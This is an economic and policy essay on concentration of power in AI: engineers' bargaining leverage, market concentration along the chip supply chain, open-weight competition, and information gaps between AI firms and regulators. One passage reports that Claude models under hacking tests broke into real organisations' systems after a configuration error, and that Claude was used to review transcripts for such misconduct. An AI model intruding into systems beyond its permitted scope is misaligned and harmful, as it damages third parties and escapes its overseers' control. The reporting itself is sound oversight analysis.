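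*Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings essay by a venture capitalist, makes a strong form of the argument about access, suggesting that staff at AI firms may be "the most powerful workforce in modern history". An accomplished technologist had told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Replacing them takes years because many need a doctorate. But the essay concedes that a single employee may be unable to stop a release, because the leaders control budgets of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. When people resign over a company's direction, others take their place, often with similar ideas.

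### Dividing the gains

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures how much being hard to replace is worth. If the members of a group join one at a time, the value each one adds depends on who is already there. A member's Shapley value is the average value that member adds across all possible orders of joining.

Take an owner, O, who has the model weights and computers, and two engineers, A and B. Nobody can produce anything alone, and the engineers can produce nothing without the owner. In the first version of the example, the owner and either one of the engineers can together produce value 1, and a second engineer adds nothing. In the second version, the work takes both engineers. The three people can join in six orders:

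| Order of joining | Who adds the 1 if either engineer is enough | Who adds the 1 if the work takes both |
|---|---|---|
| O, A, B | A | B |
| O, B, A | B | A |
| A, O, B | O | B |
| B, O, A | O | A |
| A, B, O | O | O |
| B, A, O | O | O |

If either engineer is enough, the owner completes a working group in four of the six orders in which the three people can join, and so gets 2/3 of the value. Each engineer completes it in one order and gets 1/6. If the work takes both engineers, whoever joins last completes the group, so each of the three gets 1/3. The engineers are equally skilled in both cases, but each gets twice as much when the other cannot replace them.

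In the first version, engineers do worse when they face more competition. If any one of n engineers is enough, the owner's share is n/(n + 1). With nine engineers, the owner gets 90% and each engineer gets about 1%.

If AI can do the engineers' work and the owner controls the AI, the owner can produce the full value alone. The owner then adds the full value regardless of the order in which the parties join, and so receives all of it.

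The example can also show when engineers should bargain together. If A and B can each do the job alone, agreeing to work only as a pair raises their combined share from 1/3 to 1/2, because the owner then faces a single partner. But if the work takes both of them, pairing up lowers their combined share from 2/3 to 1/2, because each gives up the power to block the work separately. A mass petition should therefore help most when its signatories are individually replaceable.

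The Shapley value is a rule for sharing gains, so real bargaining can produce a different split. It assumes that everyone knows what each person contributes, and this version of the example also assumes that the engineers get nothing if they leave. An engineer with a good offer from a competitor would get more.

### When staff have resisted

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed a letter against it, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, and soon afterwards promised not to develop AI for weapons.

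Google's staff won the dispute over Maven although fewer than one in twenty had signed the letter against it. The contract was small for a company of Google's size, and AI researchers were expensive to replace, so Google had little to lose by giving way. The staff could withhold only Google's labour, and Maven continued because other companies took over the work and supplied the Pentagon with the technology. The staff's victory inside Google did not last. In April 2024 the company dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

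Staff at OpenAI were much more united in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman returned within days and that most of the directors behind the dismissal left the board.

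The board had the formal authority to refuse, but Microsoft had computers and rights to much of OpenAI's technology, so Microsoft and the staff could probably have rebuilt most of the company without the board. The Brookings essay presents this episode as evidence of the staff's power, but Stokel-Walker also describes huge pressure from investors, who wanted Altman back as well. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The crisis is therefore good evidence that staff and investors together can defeat a board, but weaker evidence that staff can defeat investors, since both groups wanted Altman back.

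In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a competitor, in its lawsuit against the US Department of War over a military contract. The court records in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describe them as acting "in Their Personal Capacities". This is some evidence of cohesion across firms, which AI researchers have mostly lacked. But the employees only offered the judges an argument and did not threaten to stop work. Retired officers, former judges, trade associations and Catholic theologians filed briefs on the same side within a week, and in September the court ruled against Anthropic.

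The results fit the idea that staff have power when they can withhold something their employer cannot quickly replace. They also suggest that this power is limited, since staff at Google and OpenAI had most success when the owners lost little by giving in or when investors wanted the same outcome. None of the three cases shows researchers forcing a founder with majority control, such as Zuckerberg or Musk, to give up something that founder badly wanted.

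### What top researchers earn

Pay is another sign of how hard researchers are to replace. The Brookings essay put standout researchers' pay at $5 million or more a year in early 2025. Later that year, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, about $250 million over four years. That is over $60 million a year, more than three times the nearly $18 million that Dario Amodei received from Anthropic in 2025, a figure from Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

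Pay is a poor measure of who is in charge. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected before Anthropic's listing, a founder's 240 million shares would be worth around $21 billion. After giving away 80% of that, as the founders have promised, a founder would keep about $4 billion. A star researcher paid $60 million a year would need almost 70 years to earn as much, and would have no say in electing the board.

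Engineers' pay can rise even as their power falls. If the value in the Shapley example rises from 1 to 10 while each engineer's share falls from 1/3 to 1/6, an engineer's income rises from 0.33 to 1.67, but the owner needs that engineer less.

### AI that writes the code

AI can now do much of the work that made engineers hard to replace. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's securities filing (Infobae, 2026, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*). In the third quarter, the company added over 45 times as much code per engineer each day as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

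Research has moved in the same direction, but less far. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate a model's work. The amount of code is also a crude measure of progress, since a model can write a thousand lines where a careful engineer would write fifty. Even so, the increase over those six months is too large to dismiss as measurement error.

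Anthropic wants this to continue. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, its business plan centers on "closing the loop", meaning that AI improves AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If the plan succeeds completely, the result is the last case in the example with two engineers, where the owner gets everything.

Rajan and Zingales's theory suggests that engineers could lose power well before then. Engineers gained their leverage by learning on the job, and they learn less when Claude does the work. Records of what Claude tried and what failed stay on the company's computers, where an engineer's replacement can read them. The owner could also ask a model whether the staff's technical claims are true. This would give the owner some of the second opinion that owners have lacked, but it would mean trusting a model that the same staff had trained.

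The opposite view is that automation makes a few people harder to replace. Someone has to choose which experiments should get scarce computing power, notice when a model's results are wrong, and decide whether the next version is safe to train. If one engineer directs work that once took fifty people, a bad replacement could ruin as much work as those fifty used to do.

In the Shapley example, suppose that AI takes over the routine work but needs a person to direct it, and that only A can do so. A and the owner then get 1/2 each, and B gets nothing. Automation has tripled A's share, which was 1/6 when either engineer was enough. If B also learns to direct the AI, A's share falls back to 1/6. A's share therefore depends on how many people can direct the AI, and the firm has good reason to train more of them.

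The opposite view is probably right for now about a small number of senior researchers, since people still led about three-quarters of Anthropic's research in August. It is less convincing for the much larger number of engineers whose main skill was writing code. It may stop being true of the senior researchers if Claude's share keeps growing at its recent pace.

Both views imply that mass protest will become less effective. The letters at Google and OpenAI succeeded because the companies depended on the work of hundreds or thousands of people. If five people direct the models, an owner who wants to take a controversial contract has to persuade only those five, who may own a lot of the company's stock.

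## Why so few firms build the leading models

It matters less who runs an AI firm if its customers can easily go elsewhere. Economists usually measure how few firms share a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, they square each firm's market share in per cent and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four firms have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred firms with 1% each score 100. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for the four firms.

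US competition authorities use the index to decide which mergers to examine closely. Their 2023 guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, whereas the 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500. The market in the example is well above both. If its two smallest firms merged, the index would rise by 400 points, to 3,400, and the authorities would presume that the merger harms competition.

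### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each stage in the production of AI, using the figures available in July 2026.

| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest firms together) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (three largest firms together) | 2,030 |
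| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC, Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML, Netherlands) | about 10,000 |
| Rare-earth processing | 90% (China) | 8,100 |
| Production of gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Concentration rises along the supply chain from the finished model back toward the raw materials. Only models and cloud computing have a concentration index below 1,800. Akimitsu gives no index for AI chips themselves, but one firm supplies about 86% of them, and that share alone would add 86² = 7,396 to the index.

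Akimitsu squared only the shares of firms or countries listed individually in the data and left out the small ones grouped into a single remainder, so the results are lower bounds. The 8,100 for packaging, for example, includes only TSMC's 90% share, squared.

The figures for minerals measure concentration by country, whereas those for chips measure it by firm. This makes the rise in concentration look steeper than it is; China, for instance, may have many competing refiners. For models, the same change of unit raises an index based on the number of frontier models released from about 500 by firm to over 5,000 by country, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The rise from models to packaging and chip-printing machines is more reliable because all three are measured by firm.

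The figure for model use is the least reliable. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models through one account. Its users probably shop around, and the data leave out customers who buy directly from a model's developer. By revenue, the market for models may well be highly concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI alone, at about $81 billion and $70 billion a year, would put the index above 1,800 unless all other developers together earned more than about $100 billion a year from their models. Outsiders can't calculate the index exactly because Google's earnings from Gemini are hard to separate from its search and cloud business.

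A high concentration index does not prove that firms have market power. As Akimitsu acknowledges, economists such as Carl Shapiro warn that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and that measured concentration depends on where one draws the boundary of the market. For example, a ministry can choose among dozens of models to summarise letters, but it may have only two or three good choices for finding flaws in its own software before attackers do.

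AI-developing firms also buy from suppliers with much tighter monopolies than their own. American competition law cannot split up a Dutch company or create a second one like it, so governments use export controls and subsidies. China required export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its sale to the United States in 2024. Losing the supply of gallium is a greater danger than paying more for it. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, doubling its price raises that cost by 0.1%, but a manufacturer with no gallium may be unable to make the chip.

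### What keeps the number of developers small

Researchers and critics of the industry give six main reasons why few firms train frontier models. The evidence is strongest for high fixed costs and scarce chips.

The cost of training a model is fixed, however many people use it. If training costs $1 billion, that is $1,000 per customer with a million customers but $10 with a hundred million. Akimitsu cites a 2025 study by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, who found that such economies of scale push the market toward a few large firms. Marciniak adds that the advantage compounds, because better models attract customers whose payments finance the next computers.

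A single training run may cost less than many people assumed. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million. Few universities could afford this, but it is a small sum for a company that has just raised $81.3 billion. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models could have used more operations, because the disclosure covers only "most" models. A developer also has to pay for staff, failed experiments and the computers that serve its customers.

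Even firms with enough money must wait for chips. The largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Yet demand for the output of AI models seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Shortages favour firms that can reserve capacity years ahead. Electricity adds to the delay, since a typical new US power plant waits about five years for a grid connection, according to Akimitsu's figures.

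**Cloud partnerships.** Developers without their own data centres made deals with companies that had them. According to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft gave OpenAI cheap computing in return for billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's revenue. The institute argues that cloud companies gain if computing stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if models become more efficient, because people then use the models more.

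The deals between AI developers and cloud companies are well documented, but their effect on concentration is mixed. Without a cloud partner, OpenAI and Anthropic might never have challenged Google. The partnerships therefore probably increased the number of firms competing to build leading models, while making the added competitors dependent on three cloud companies.

High pay shows that experienced researchers are scarce, but it is weaker evidence that their scarcity keeps the number of firms small, because researchers can leave and start competitors, as former OpenAI employees did when they founded Anthropic.

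Firms with many users can learn from what those users ask and which answers they accept. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that companies obtain this data cheaply, through billions of small exchanges of data for services in which no single user has any bargaining power. They expect the value to go to whoever can collect and process the most information. They do not measure this, and the ranking of the firms does not support it well. Meta has billions of users but earns less AI revenue than Anthropic, which started with none.

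**Unreleased models.** METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence that a developer gains from using its own models before anyone else can. Anthropic gave METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, unusually deep access. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, summarises the result in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026): Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and AI's own research work is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

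Cotra calculates that for overall AI progress to double, researchers would have to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms, so the algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments grows no faster than before, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work roughly four to nine times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

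Other estimates are lower or less certain. Kwa (2026), also at METR, used the amount of code Anthropic's staff produced in the second quarter of 2026 to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output, but some colleagues disagreed. Outsiders cannot easily resolve this disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

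Faster research at Anthropic increases concentration only if competitors cannot speed up in the same way. They can buy access to its released models, but those may not be its best. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% in mid-2026 on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, an earlier model. OpenAI and Google also have unreleased models, so faster research is more likely to separate the leading firms from everyone else than to put one firm ahead of all the others.

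### Open weights and Chinese competitors

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the main force against concentration. Several groups have measured how long the best open-weight models take to match earlier closed models.

| What was compared | Date of the result | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
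| Cyber abilities (UK AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber abilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The British figures come from Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), and the others from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But some private testers rely on outside companies to run the open models, and those companies may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap.

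In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to keep chasing closed ones and warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities they lack. For much everyday work, the lag may not matter. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. A lag of a few months matters much more in cyber security, where an attacker with the better model can find a flaw before the defender does. The same lag also means a larger difference in ability when progress speeds up. If models improve twice as fast, a four-month lag leaves a competitor as far behind in ability as an eight-month lag did before.

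Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In the data Akimitsu used, Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 frontier models in 2025 and American ones released 68. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of use on OpenRouter. These models give a company that wants a cheap coding assistant more alternatives, but a Western defence ministry may refuse to use them and so face a more concentrated market. The competition also depends on developers continuing to publish their models' weights, and a firm that catches up with the frontier may decide to sell access instead.

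### Copying and cheaper training

Distillation helps firms catch up with the leaders. A firm sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The firm gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without repeating it. The AI Now Institute reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek is widely believed to have used OpenAI's o1 in this way to build R1, the model that unsettled stock markets in January 2025.

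Vincent and colleagues argue that AI labs face a familiar problem because information is expensive to produce and nearly free to copy. Labs that trained on other people's writing now find competitors training on their models' outputs. This practice, called distillation, cannot easily help a competitor overtake the leader, since it depends on the leader's outputs. It also does not work on an unreleased model, which gives developers another reason to delay a release.

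The computation needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to better algorithms, data and training techniques. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on a general index of ability, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as many, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

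Kaplan likewise attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. For example, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gains came from later training, in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results.

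Better algorithms make last year's abilities cheaper to reproduce, but they don't necessarily let more firms build the leading models, because the leaders can use them too and have more computers to run them on. Some algorithms also help more at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, the Transformer cut the computing needed for the same result by a factor of about 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations, 28 in runs of 10¹⁷, and an estimated 91 in the larger runs of 2017. A firm with little computing power would therefore have gained much less from the same idea.

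Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. But if secret algorithms explain most of the leaders' advantage, a competitor with enough money for chips could fail for lack of knowledge. The barrier to entry would then be more like the specialized knowledge that protects a technical elite than the capital costs that protect a steel company.

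### From market share to political power

The leading firms in a highly concentrated market may gain political power, though not automatically. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales described how this could happen. Market power brings a firm extra profits, which it can spend on influence. The firm also has a reason to spend them this way, because a change in the law could take those profits away. If it wins favourable rules, they protect its market position and the profits continue. Zingales called this the "Medici vicious circle", after the family of bankers who ruled Florence.

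An example shows why concentration should help with lobbying. Suppose a rule would save an industry $1 billion, split in proportion to market share, and a campaign for it costs $150 million. A firm with 40% of the market would gain $400 million and so would pay for the campaign alone, while a firm with 1% would gain $10 million and would rather let someone else pay.

Firms in a fragmented industry can lobby together if they want the same thing. A hundred firms with 1% of the market each could set up an association and pay it $1.5 million apiece to lobby for them. The United States has thousands of car dealers, all small compared with the carmakers, yet they persuaded many states to forbid carmakers from selling new cars directly to the public.

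Large firms may also work against each other. In January 2021, Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a proposed law that would make it pay news publishers. Microsoft, which owns the competing search engine Bing, publicly supported the law. Parliament passed an amended version in February, and Google kept its search engine there. A monopoly does not guarantee political success either. AT&T controlled most of the US telephone system but still had to split itself up in 1984 after the government sued.

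Courts, rivals and voters can therefore interrupt the circle that Zingales described. In AI, the circle would probably work through rules that only large firms can afford to follow. A licence costing $50 million per model would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's yearly revenue, but it could ruin a start-up.

Anthropic's recent position on regulation does not fit this pattern neatly. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that the company wants safety rules for large developers to cover models trained with 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the level it had earlier supported. Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. That is the company's own account, but a rule limited to large developers would at least spare start-ups.

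AI firms are likely to be most united where they share a cost. All of them train on text and images that other people made, so they all gain if they can use this material cheaply, however fiercely they compete for customers. The writers, artists and researchers who make it are numerous and scattered. Vincent and colleagues want them to bargain as a group, and ask governments to clarify that such groups are legal, because sellers who agree on prices may break competition law.

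## What the firms know that governments do not

Officials could accept having few suppliers if they could check what those suppliers told them. How well they can check depends on the knowledge gap, which is the difference between what developers and officials know about an AI system that the officials regulate, buy or use.

### When the expert is a vendor

The German sociologist Max Weber described a similar problem inside government. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, he compared the politician in charge of a ministry to an amateur facing experts. The minister has the legal right to decide, but the officials know the law, the budget and what went wrong in earlier attempts. They owe this advantage partly to their training and partly to the ministry's files, which they keep secret from outsiders.

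Weber made an exception for business because he thought companies knew more about their own trade than officials did. He reasoned that a company loses money when it gets a figure wrong, while an official who makes the same mistake usually keeps the job. An AI-developing firm is such a company, and when it sells a model to a ministry, it also takes on part of the expert official's role.

A minister has less control over a vendor than over an official. The minister can order an official to answer a question, move an uncooperative one to another post, and keep the files when that person retires. A vendor owes the ministry only what the contract and the law require. Its income also depends on whether the ministry buys a new system, while an official's salary does not. But vendors have competitors, so a ministry can pay one AI firm to look for flaws in another firm's model, whereas it cannot hire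 a second civil service to check the one it has.

Farrell and Fourcade describe how bureaucracies used filing cabinets and memoranda to sort people into categories, which greatly increased what states could do. When a ministry uses a hosted model, many of the comparable records are on the developer's computers, including what the ministry's staff asked and how the model answered.

### Four kinds of ignorance

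Officials can be ignorant about an AI system in four ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

| What officials lack | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that the developer hides or has not yet shared | An unreleased model can find weaknesses in encryption. | Disclosure, whether voluntary or compulsory |
| Sight of the developer's conduct | A team skips a safety test to meet a deadline. | Inspectors, access to logs, whistleblowers |
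| Expertise | An agency receives the test results but has nobody who can spot a badly designed test. | Hiring, training, independent advisers |
| Knowledge that developers lack too | Nobody can say how a model will behave in a situation unlike any in its tests. | Research |

Economists call withheld facts "hidden information" and unobserved conduct "hidden action". A car insurer, for example, may not know that a new customer has poor eyesight, and cannot see whether the customer texts while driving.

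A developer has an advantage over officials when it withholds facts from them, when they cannot see what it does, or when they lack expertise that it has. It has no such advantage when neither side knows something, because it cannot exploit knowledge it lacks. It might still gain if officials overestimated its understanding, but that advantage would come from hiding how little it knew.

Applying the wrong remedy wastes money. A thousand pages of technical documents are of little use to an agency without engineers, and hiring a hundred engineers achieves little if the evidence never leaves the developer's servers.

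### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers had found with the model Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and the company published both.

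*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They named no algorithms and said they saw no immediate threat to the public.

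For a time, researchers at two companies knew something about the security of the internet that they had not yet told the government. The companies say they reported it promptly, but they are withholding the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot check this.

The information had practical value. In June, President Trump had given federal agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own move to take several more years, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. If they had kept the information to themselves, they could have protected themselves while the government followed its slower timetable.

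Outside experts had to guess. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected some of the other guesses. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, inferred from the algorithms flagged in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack, using ordinary computers, on the 256-bit elliptic curves that protect much of the web. These people knew as much about cryptography as almost anyone, and they were guessing because the facts had been withheld.

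After the firms reported their findings, they and the government had information that the public did not. The firms consulted officials closely about what to publish and when. According to Soghoian, people who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they talk. This looks more like a partnership than like firms exploiting the government's ignorance.

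The government may also have known already. The NSA claims to employ more mathematicians than any other organisation in the United States, and it keeps its codebreaking successes secret. If it found the same weaknesses years ago, the companies had no advantage over the NSA, although they still knew more than most other agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets civilian encryption standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms and seemed to address only research that Anthropic had already made public. One part of the government can therefore be well informed while the agency responsible for a rule is not, or at least cannot say what it knows.

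Governments can create knowledge gaps for one another too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, usually tests new frontier models before their release. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that in September 2026 the White House asked both firms to hold back new models from AISI until US officials had reviewed them. A US official explained the request by saying "they're American companies". British officials lacked access because of an allied government's request, whatever the firms wanted.

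Secrets about what a model can do may not last long. Open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber abilities by only a few months, and AISI found that this gap had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Once others have a model as good as the one that found a weakness, they can look for the weakness themselves.

### Conduct that leaves traces only in the developer's records

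Officials know much less about what happens inside a company day to day. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models, while being tested on their hacking skills, broke into other organisations' real computer systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

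Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did. Only in August, while collecting material to share with METR, the independent testing group, did the company discover that its search had missed some transcripts. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the four.

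For about seven months, the developer did not know about an incident recorded in its own files. If an inspector had asked about it in May, the developer would have given a wrong answer in good faith. The incident came to light during preparation for an outside review, which suggests that outside access can help even before reviewers find anything themselves. The wider search also depended on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct by other Claude models, and officials cannot repeat that search without the transcripts.

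Anthropic chose to publish all of this. A developer that never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to report. Officials who judge firms by the number of incidents they disclose may therefore penalise the most careful one.

### Government staff and pay

Even with full access, an agency needs staff who can interpret what it sees. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute, founded in November 2023, as the world's largest government team for research on AI safety and security. In 2025 it had a little over 100 technical staff. OpenAI alone had about 770 employees in November 2023 and has since grown several times larger.

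Pay makes it hard for governments to catch up. In 2025 the maximum salary on the main US federal pay scale was $195,200, and AISI advertised jobs at up to about £145,000. Top researchers in industry were earning $5 million or more, about 26 times the US maximum. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because an agency can do good work without top researchers. But Anthropic was also advertising ordinary research engineering jobs at more than $300,000, plus shares in the company.

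New AI PhDs have also moved toward industry. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which draws on a survey of universities in the United States and Canada, 41% of them took jobs in industry in 2011 and 42% stayed in academia. By 2022, the shares were 71% and 20%. Around 1% have gone into government. The drop in academia's share matters to governments because academics are the obvious people to ask for an independent opinion.

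Governments can hire well despite low pay. AISI has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind who could have earned far more by staying. The United States has been less consistent. In March 2025 it closed 18F, an in-house team of software specialists that worked for other agencies, and in December it announced a "Tech Force" of about 1,000 technologists, on terms of up to two years and salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Knowledge of frontier AI goes out of date quickly, so regularly hiring people from industry may suit an agency better than relying on career officials. However, someone who expects to return to industry in two years may be reluctant to confront a company they might later work for.

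### Formal and real authority

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole showed in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) how a better-informed party can end up making decisions that legally belong to someone else. The party with the legal right to decide then has formal authority without real authority.

Suppose an agency is considering several ways of using AI to screen benefit claims. Some would work well and some would be disastrous. If the agency understands the options, it picks the one it likes best. If only the vendor understands them, the vendor recommends its own favourite, and the agency accepts because guessing would be riskier and the vendor's favourite is usually tolerable. If neither understands the options, the agency does nothing.

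The vendor therefore decides whenever it is well informed and the agency is not. If the agency is well informed in 20% of cases and the vendor in 90%, the vendor decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. If the agency is instead well informed in 60% of cases, the vendor's share halves to 0.4 × 0.9 = 36%.

| Agency well informed | Vendor well informed | Agency decides | Vendor effectively decides | Neither knows enough |
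|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 60% | 90% | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | 28% | 12% |

The last row of the table allows for a side effect that Aghion and Tirole emphasised. A vendor whose advice the agency often overrules has less reason to study the agency's problems. If the vendor becomes well informed in only 70% of cases, neither side knows enough in 12% of cases, up from 8% at the start.

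Expertise still benefits the agency on balance in this example. Suppose the vendor and the agency favour the same option 70% of the time. The agency then gets the option it wants in 70% of cases when it is poorly informed (0.2 + 0.7 × 0.72), and in 80% when it is well informed but the vendor has become lazy (0.6 + 0.7 × 0.28).

These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The multiplication also assumes that the agency's knowledge is unrelated to the vendor's. If the agency understood only easy cases that the vendor understood too, the vendor would decide 90% − 20% = 70% of cases, which is nearly the same. The model is more useful for showing that an agency can gain a lot of real authority without knowing as much as the vendor. In the second row, the agency is well informed about far fewer cases than the vendor but makes most of the decisions.

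### What a firm can credibly tell a regulator

An agency that lacks information could ask the firm for it, but the firm benefits from some answers more than others. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analyzed this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), which studies "cheap talk", statements that the speaker can make without expense or penalty and that the listener cannot verify.

Suppose a regulator must set the strictness of a safety rule between 0 (no rule) and 1 (a ban). Only the firm knows how strict the rule needs to be, and to the regulator every value is equally likely. The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it sets and the strictness needed, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The firm's loss is calculated the same way, except that the firm wants the rule to be 0.1 less strict than needed.

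The firm cannot credibly state an exact number. If the regulator believed exact numbers, a firm that knew 0.6 was needed would say 0.5. A regulator that expected this would add 0.1 to whatever it heard, so the firm would say 0.4, and the understatement would grow until the numbers meant nothing.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the firm says only "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the regulator picks the middle of the range it hears, which is 0.35 or 0.85. If the strictness needed is exactly 0.7, the firm wants 0.6, which is halfway between 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no preference between the two statements. The firm prefers 0.35 if less is needed and 0.85 if more is needed, so it tells the truth in both cases.

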